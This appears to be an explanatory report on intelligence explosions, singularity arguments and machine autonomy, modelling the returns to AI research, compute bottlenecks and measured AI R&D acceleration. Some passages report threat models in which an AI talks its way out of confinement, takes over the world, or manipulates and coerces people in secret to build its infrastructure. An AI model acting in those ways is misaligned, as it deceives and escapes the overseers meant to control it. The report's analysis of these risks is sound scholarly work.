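# Intelligence explosions, institutions and machine autonomy

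## Singularity, intelligence explosion and machine autonomy

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do the AI research, so years of progress happen in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s. Writers usually discuss it alongside the technological singularity, a time when technological change outruns human prediction or control, and machine autonomy, the prospect that machines come to run without people or beyond their control. The three need not occur together, though popular accounts tend to treat them as one event. AI could improve very fast while human companies own every computer and human technicians keep the power on. Machines could also escape human control even if AI improves slowly.

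How far one of these leads to another depends partly on institutions. Institutions here are the rules and organisations that allocate resources and power, such as markets, firms, property law, courts, regulators, legislatures and armies.

### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of what he promised his readers was a theory of the brain. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected machines of that kind to design all the later ones. The explosion itself takes him three sentences, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes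 at the start of a long attempt to turn them into a proper argument. With the gap left showing, the reasoning runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. *(Unproved.)* Each machine in the line does design a better successor, the gains do not dwindle, and each round takes less time than the last.
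5. So, once an ultraintelligent machine exists, machine intelligence shoots up and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote "unquestionably" where step 4 belongs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of the feedback loop, treats the repetition as implicit in Good's argument, which seems fair. But step 4 contains more than repetition, and one part of it can fail even if the others hold.

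Chalmers uses the term "proportionality thesis" for the assumption that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems, and he regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. He describes one way it could fail, in which a 10% improvement is followed by one of 5%, then one of 2.5%, and so on. Each machine could then improve on the last forever without the series getting more than about 21% above its starting point. If every generation instead gains 10%, intelligence rises a hundredfold within forty-nine generations.

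Chalmers leans towards the thesis. He points out that even among people, fairly small differences in design ability seem to have huge effects. Turing's abilities led to the computer, while an average person's lead to nothing comparable. This is some evidence that ability matters a lot at a given moment, but weaker evidence that the next design problem will be no harder than the last, which the thesis requires. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment" (how much more thinking power a system gets by using its thinking power to improve itself) as an open problem. Economists have since expressed a version of this problem in equations, in which a single number, the returns to research, represents how strongly added effort overcomes the growing difficulty of new ideas.

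The time each round takes matters just as much. Chalmers quotes a 1996 scenario by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AI systems do the work, each doubling also speeds up the workers, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a quantity reaching infinity at a finite time. If each round also brings a 10% gain in intelligence, the forty-nine generations of the earlier example take a little under four years. If each generation continues to take two years, the same forty-nine take ninety-eight years, which few people would call an explosion.

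Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Something the equations leave out, such as a physical limit, would prevent it. So the mathematical singularity is best treated as a feature of certain models, and the open question is how long actual growth might follow them.

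Institutions matter to Good's argument because they can affect whether anyone, human or machine, builds the successor. Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems. War or a shortage of energy or money could stop them. People might also lose the inclination to continue, or prevent the work by "legal, financial, and military means", and advanced AI systems might themselves decline to build successors. Chalmers considers these failures of motivation the most likely obstacle, though he thinks it far from obvious that any obstacle will appear. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about prevention, their consensus was that the American government would not try it, because stopping would raise the chance that a foreign power achieved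 superintelligence first.

Recursive self-improvement is different from all this, because it means only that AI systems contribute to making better AI systems. Ord uses the term even for cases where people still do almost all of the work, and for cases where the gains soon taper off or only multiply the speed of progress by some factor. AI already helps write the code for new AI systems, and it has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation central to AI training. These are instances of recursive self-improvement, but they don't establish step 4.

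### What Vinge and Kurzweil meant by the singularity

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, developed the idea into a thesis in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). For him, the essential event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded". Without that, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches. Vinge is mostly interested in the limits of foresight, whereas Good describes a mechanism. Vinge allows for several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology.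 He said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues from the historical record that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so the rate of progress keeps rising. He estimates that this rate doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period of very rapid change, with extreme but finite growth rates, that irreversibly transforms human life. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil believes that people today can say meaningful things about what comes after the singularity.

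In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted these positions into three schools and observed that their strong versions conflict, although the modest versions support one another. For example, anyone who extends today's smooth curve in computer hardware to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither make the future unpredictable, as Vinge held, nor push progress off the curve, as Good's mechanism implies.

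Good, Vinge and Kurzweil also disagree about control, which matters more for this report. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit that condition, though Vinge's includes it. Vinge did not expect the machine to be docile. He wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would talk its way out of confinement, that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than unrestricted rivals, and that laws against building it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology, so that civilisation stays human in his extended sense of the word. He predicts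 that superhuman intelligences will look to unenhanced people like "transcendent servants", although he warns in the same essay that progress will get out of our control.

None of these forecasts follows from a growth rate. Vinge's case against rules and bans, for example, rests on competition between firms and between states, so it is a claim about institutions. It might be right, but it needs evidence about how firms and states behave, which no argument about machine intelligence can provide.

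### Three kinds of machine autonomy

"Autonomy" covers at least three different conditions.

- **Operational autonomy** is an AI system's ability to carry out long tasks without human supervision.
- **Self-sufficient AI** means AI systems which, together with their chips, power plants and robots, could maintain and multiply themselves if every human vanished.
- **Independent control of resources** means AI systems directing resources to ends that no human or human institution can overrule.

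Suppose a company has an AI agent rewrite a large program, and the agent works for several days with nobody checking on it. The agent has high operational autonomy but no other kind, because it runs on servers that other people maintain and on an account that the company pays for, and one employee can stop it by closing the account.

In an entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil described computers coming out of "fully-automated factories with human guidance but limited direct intervention". Even without that limited intervention, people could still own such a factory, decide what it makes, keep the profits and shut it down. The factory would also not be self-sufficient, because its electricity and spare parts come from outside. For that, the whole AI production stack, which is everything needed to make and run AI systems, from mines and chip factories to power plants and data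 centres, would have to be automated to the same degree. Even then, shareholders could own all of it and courts could enforce their ownership, because the definition covers only what would happen if people disappeared, not who gives the orders while they are still here.

An AI system could control resources without being self-sufficient. For example, it might have a fortune that no bank, court or government could freeze, but would stop running without the technicians it pays to replace failed chips and the electricians it pays to maintain its power supply. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee is much more doubtful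 about self-sufficiency but accepts that a similar scenario is theoretically possible, in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its directions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can take over the work, and that it would take tens of millions of people.

He also says he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. This matters for the definition, because if the technicians could stop the system by refusing to work, people can overrule it and its control is not independent. If the system can always hire replacements, its dependence on human labour doesn't let anyone overrule it. Which is true will depend on whether the workers can act together, and so on unions, laws and governments.

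### Four questions

Distinguishing the three conditions leaves four questions: how fast AI improves, whether institutions can respond in time, whether machines can do without human labour, and who ends up directing the resources.

Knowing how fast an intelligence explosion would be doesn't settle whether institutions could govern it. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law will be too late for an explosion that lasts one year, but a rule already in force when the explosion starts may still work. The candidates Ord lists are careful monitoring, limits on how much capability may rise per month, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches. Whether anyone adopts them depends on rivalry and political will. Slow progress would give governments more time, but they might not use it. Rules that people obey would also change the speed of progress, so it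 is hard to forecast the pace of AI as a purely engineering question and add the politics afterwards.

Even if institutions fail to respond, machines might still need people for almost everything physical. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a "software" explosion, which improvements in AI software alone can drive, from an "AI-technology" explosion, which also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion, which needs AI-driven improvements in chip production as well. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first and chip production last. Chip production also has the longest delays, because it requires building new factories. In a software explosion, AI could therefore improve rapidly while people still made every chip it ran on.

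The reverse is possible too. Robots could spread through mines and factories during years of unremarkable AI progress, with every regulator's approval. As Cotra points out, self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people keep building and maintaining the power plants, an AI population that could have learned to do that work might still struggle if those people disappeared.

If machines could operate without human labour, workers would lose much of their bargaining power. Owners might lose nothing, at least while courts and police kept enforcing their claims. The fourth question therefore has more possible answers than "people" or "machines". An intelligence explosion too fast for any regulator to keep up with could leave the directors of one company, or one government, in control of the resources, with no machine independently controlling anything.

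Humans could lose control to machines that direct people and resources while still depending on human workers. Cotra notes that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure for them, perhaps in secret.

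## How AI research can speed itself up

Good's argument assumed without proof that each machine builds a better successor, and does so faster than its predecessor did. Economists already had an equation for how research effort turns into progress. With one substitution, it gives the exact condition under which this assumption holds, in terms of quantities that people can at least try to measure.

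### The feedback equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of technical progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is below 1, doubling the number less than doubles the speed. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

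Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. This matches experience outside AI. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

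In AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Now suppose AI systems can do all of the research as well as people can. The number of researchers is then however many copies the available compute can run. If C is the compute set aside for this, and C stays fixed, then

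L = C · A

because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A again gives the growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress keeps accelerating with no extra chips and no extra people. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. If they are equal, growth is exponential. The usual way to state the condition is that the returns to research, r = λ/β, must be above 1.

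Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 at the same point, so the threshold is the same, but the values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. All the estimates below are of the ratio.

The substitution L = C · A assumes full automation, and it makes AI researchers more numerous but no cleverer. Ord remarks that the result is really a model of a "labour explosion", and he treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. But it is a lower bound only if the rest of the model holds, and the equation leaves out experiments that need more chips and training runs that take months.

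### Why the time per round matters

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A makes ideas harder to find, which alone would cut the growth rate by 24%. But the same chips can then run twice as many researchers, which alone would raise it by 52%. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 15%, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 7.7 years, at which point A becomes infinite in the equation.

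But if no doubling can take less than three months, acceleration ends after ten doublings, since the tenth takes about three and a half months and the eleventh would take exactly three. By then 5.8 years have passed and A is about a thousand times its starting value. From then on A grows exponentially, by a factor of sixteen a year, and doubles four times as fast as it did at the start.

A floor like this could come from what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. The doubling time also depends on how much each round achieves. The example assumes that the two change together, which is right if every round improves A by the same proportion. But if each round improves A by a larger proportion than the last, the doubling time can keep shrinking while the generation time stays the same. For example, if each round takes three months and successive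 rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256, A rises about 33,000-fold in a year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds can happen by then.

The rapidly shrinking generation times that Ord requires for a singularity are not enough on their own. The gains must also not shrink so fast that A levels off. Being far above the line on one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, no amount of progress per round produces a singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, tiny gains will do. (The wait for infinity would then be about 101 years, so whether growth is singular in the mathematical sense tells us very little about how fast it is in any given decade.)

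Some smooth equations also grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord's main example is dA/dt = A · log A, which could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the research population. Kurzweil preferred this form for the same reason, and found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such cases make up a narrow range of smooth equations, but Ord argues that they become the default once progress comes in rounds of some minimum length.

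How short a round of improvement can get is an engineering question. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Ord gives examples of loops that take decades (developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines), months (improving pretraining) and seconds (an agent rewriting the software tools around it). He expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Developers can also train a finished model further instead of starting again, which would shorten the round, but nobody seems to know how much a model can be improved this way.

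### Estimates of the returns to research

If a field has been growing steadily, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of A, because otherwise growth would be speeding up or slowing down. So r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the Jones model to historical data from computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the wide 90% credible intervals: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. Other researchers had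 earlier estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess.

Even the central figures are open to doubt. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the distinct authors who had published in each field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Compute was growing fast throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r too high for a world with fixed compute. But most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, which makes r too low. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions in this debate "shakier than most people realize" and argue for experiments instead.

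Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if these estimates held. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of about four and a half months, a recent estimate for software improvements alone. The pace of progress would then rise tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

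This timetable is uncertain even if the estimates of r are right. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β, and many pairs of λ and β give the same r. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, the same calculation gives about three years instead of 17 months. The 17-month figure assumes a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. The usual form of the Jones model caps λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way.

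### Compute and parallel work

Researchers need chips both to run experiments and to run the AI systems that devise them. If experiments are essential to progress, a large number of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and they examined how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. The result is an elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, each input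 can largely replace the other, whereas if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back progress.

Their simplest model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could make up for scarce compute. Their other model treats the number of *frontier-sized* experiments as the input, reasoning that a test worth running on a large model costs more as models grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't help much either, because they make experiments and full training runs cheaper by the same proportion, so a company can still afford only the same number of frontier-sized experiments.

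The two results imply different conditions for an explosion. With an elasticity above 1, the condition is the familiar λ > β. With an elasticity below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. In that case human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. They acknowledge that if the ratio changed much over time, the frontier result in particular could be badly wrong. The simple model's optimistic result is also fragile. When they calculate compute prices differently, its elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

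Other evidence gives some support to the pessimistic model. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that matter most at large scale also need the most compute to find and test. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that AI systems might get better at this.

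A bottleneck of this kind can still leave room for a lot of progress. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson considers a version in which compute and labour are mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about thirtyfold, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about twelve days. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If the formula gives the two inputs equal weight, lowering the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.5 cuts the maximum speed-up from 32 times to 2, and at zero there is no speed-up. So knowing that compute and labour are complements isn't enough to tell whether years of progress could fit into months.

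Even with plenty of chips, there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if AI systems with expert ability need about as much compute to run as today's systems. The leading companies currently employ thousands. The Jones equation assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds progress by the same proportion, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 100 million to 200 million.

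Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks this assumption is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. In AI research, too, some computations must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other and combine what they learn.

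Trammell therefore adds to the model what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools that let more researchers work productively at the same time, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard conclusion holds. If they lag behind the workforce but still improve faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In his model, an r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

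Trammell doesn't claim that AI research is in the unfavourable case. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs, and new copies don't need years of training, so moving from people to machines might bring a large one-off increase in how many can work together. But AI researchers are also much less varied than people, which would reduce any increase. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate work. This seems a good use of a few million dollars, because much of the argument depends on what a very large workforce could do.

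### Efficiency and capability

All of these models begin after AI has taken over the research completely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the period before that, when people still do part of it. He splits research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of these tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on them per unit of compute.

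He shows that an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and that neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very quickly but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but a fixed amount of computing work has to be spread across all of them. The returns figure for each must be above 1. Full automation is not required, as long as the human share of the work keeps shrinking quickly.

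For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four published estimates into a logarithmic growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about a 2.5-fold increase each year. He divides this by 0.86, the growth rate of research staff, and gets returns of 1.07.

Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. He uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time, and it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training compute, he gets capability returns of 3.45. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a task's length captures its difficulty, and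 METR's tasks are not a sample of the work inside an AI company.

Both estimates are highly uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges in the literature and found an explosion in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and his model leaves out the experiment bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Efficiency is usually the harder condition to meet, with lower returns than capability in 80% of the draws. Learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. AI companies could measure this rate much better than outsiders can.

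### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the present feedback loop. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate on its own, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

1. The returns to research. They take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year and research inputs to triple as well, so the figure is ln 3/ln 3 = 1.
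2. The gain in capability from better algorithms. In Epoch AI's data the index rises by about 6.5 points when the logarithm of training compute rises by 1, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.
3. The extra research productivity from each point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they solve for it.

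The condition is 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* must be above 0.154, meaning each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

One estimate of how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff in a company survey estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. That is a gain of (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9%, per point. The strength of the whole loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

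Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because it relies on people's judgments of their own productivity and because labour is only one input to research. That would put the true strength lower. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the latest models may be worth more.

The result depends just as much on setting the returns to research at exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, 1.89, the threshold falls to 1/(1.89 × 6.5) = 0.081, which 0.087 just exceeds. This comparison is rough because Ho and Whitfill count only people as research input, while Cunningham and colleagues also count compute. Still, the finding that 0.087 is below the threshold is a best guess from one reasonable set of assumptions, and a different reasonable set reverses it.

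METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

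METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included, and it may not apply to messier work because the tasks mostly have clear right answers.

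Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It adds that those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

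Some readers took the doubling as a sign that full automation is close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. That could be right, but the doubling is weak evidence about whether the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding people and chips throughout the period. Nobody has tested whether the acceleration would continue if those outside inputs stopped growing.

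In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with a constant strength *s* below 1 eventually multiplies the progress that growth in outside inputs would have produced alone by 1/(1 − *s*). Growth in those inputs produces some progress, which makes research more productive, which produces a bit more progress, and so on. With *s* at 0.56, the multiplier is about 2.3. So a loop with only a little over half the strength needed to sustain progress by itself could eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress, which is roughly the effect METR found. If staff and compute then stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down.

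A loop of strength 0.9 would multiply progress tenfold and would still fade without outside growth. At strength 1 or above, the sum has no limit. The size of a speed-up therefore doesn't show whether the loop's strength is above or below 1, although speed-ups that keep getting larger while outside inputs grow steadily would suggest that the loop is getting stronger. But Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without assumptions about the shape of the curve. For example, monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and continues in that pattern never reaches a singularity, even though it looks like the approach to one.

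### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will go through a long period of accelerating growth in general intelligence and become far more intelligent than humans. He argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite: ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks hold up whole processes, physical resources are limited, and huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in measured ability.

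Ideas do get harder to find, and the standard model already includes this as β. That would settle the matter if the research workforce were fixed, but here the workforce grows with A. The estimates of r don't firmly establish whether it grows fast enough to compensate. Most of the central estimates for AI are above 1, but the one for chess is below 1, and the fast growth of compute may have inflated the AI estimates. Thorstad can therefore reasonably doubt that returns are high enough, but the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't by itself show that they are too low.

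His point about bottlenecks has better support. Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, Josephson's finding and Trammell's argument about parallel work all describe ways progress could stall even with r above 1. A shortage of data could also stall it. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own checked attempts instead, but biology may need slower feedback from the real world. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, which is some evidence against an early stall but only weak evidence about later years or a workforce thousands of times larger.

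Everyone in this debate accepts that there are physical limits, and Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1. They disagree about how much progress comes first. In the worked example above, A rises a thousandfold before acceleration ends. Ord lists several ceilings far below the limits of physics, such as the best that neural networks can do and gaps in the available training data. Any of these might end acceleration early, but nobody has measured how far away they are, so the objection that limits exist leaves mostly open how much progress would come before them.

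The comparison between computing power and ability is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale used to measure ability. Ord gives the example of chess, where researchers often describe progress as merely linear because they measure it in Elo ratings, which are logarithms of playing strength. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, the Epoch index rises by a roughly constant number of points for each doubling of compute. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by asking how much each extra point helps research, and the strength of their loop is the same whichever scale they use.

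Thorstad's complaint about the burden of proof was fair against Chalmers, who supported the crucial premise by comparing Turing with an average person. The estimates now available don't show that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, but they put the decisive quantities close enough to their thresholds that ordinary measurement errors could change the answer. That makes it hard to keep treating the hypothesis as extraordinary. Most of the practical worries also don't require self-sustaining acceleration. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of human-only progress every year.

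## Whether an explosion needs the rest of the economy

The estimates so far treat AI research as self-contained, with its own researchers and a fixed stock of chips. A real AI company buys chips and electricity from other firms, learns from its rivals' papers and products, and relies on money from customers and investors. If progress can accelerate without these outside contributions, a single project could become far more capable than the firms, courts and governments around it before they had changed much. Suppliers and customers would grow along with the project if progress also depends on them, and they would keep some influence over it.

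### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this online with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving its own abilities very quickly.) Both men took seriously the idea that machine intelligence could transform the world, but they disagreed about whether the change would start in one place and stay there.

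Yudkowsky's case for a single project needs four premises:

1. An AI system that can do AI research can use each improvement straight away to look for the next. He calls this recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs.
2. The improvements go into the thinking itself. Earlier inventions gave people better tools but left their brains as they were.
3. The gains are large enough to keep the process going for a long time.
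4. The project needs little that outsiders could withhold, and they cannot copy its gains as fast as it makes new ones.

If all four hold, a project with a modest lead could outgrow the rest of the world combined. The third concerns returns to research, on which the evidence is close to even. Hanson's objections mostly concern the fourth.

Hanson notes that tools have always helped people improve other tools. Sometimes a set of tools improves together unusually fast, but such bursts usually run out, and he counts at most three in history that substantially changed the world's growth rate. He imagines a company called UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money to improve a set of tools in secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. An investor would want strong evidence that this plan could work, and Hanson asks why anyone should accept less evidence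 for an AI project.

Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team displaced almost nobody, despite this head start in the most powerful technology of the century. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argues that this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights to become effective, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

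Yudkowsky answered that recursivity and cumulative advantage explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. This seems right about Engelbart, because a mouse and a hypertext editor speed up only a small part of an engineer's work, and a loop running through them would have been far too weak to sustain itself. But human brains are also a weak precedent, since they took over only once, and it took many thousands of years. Hanson said he couldn't see that AI systems have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

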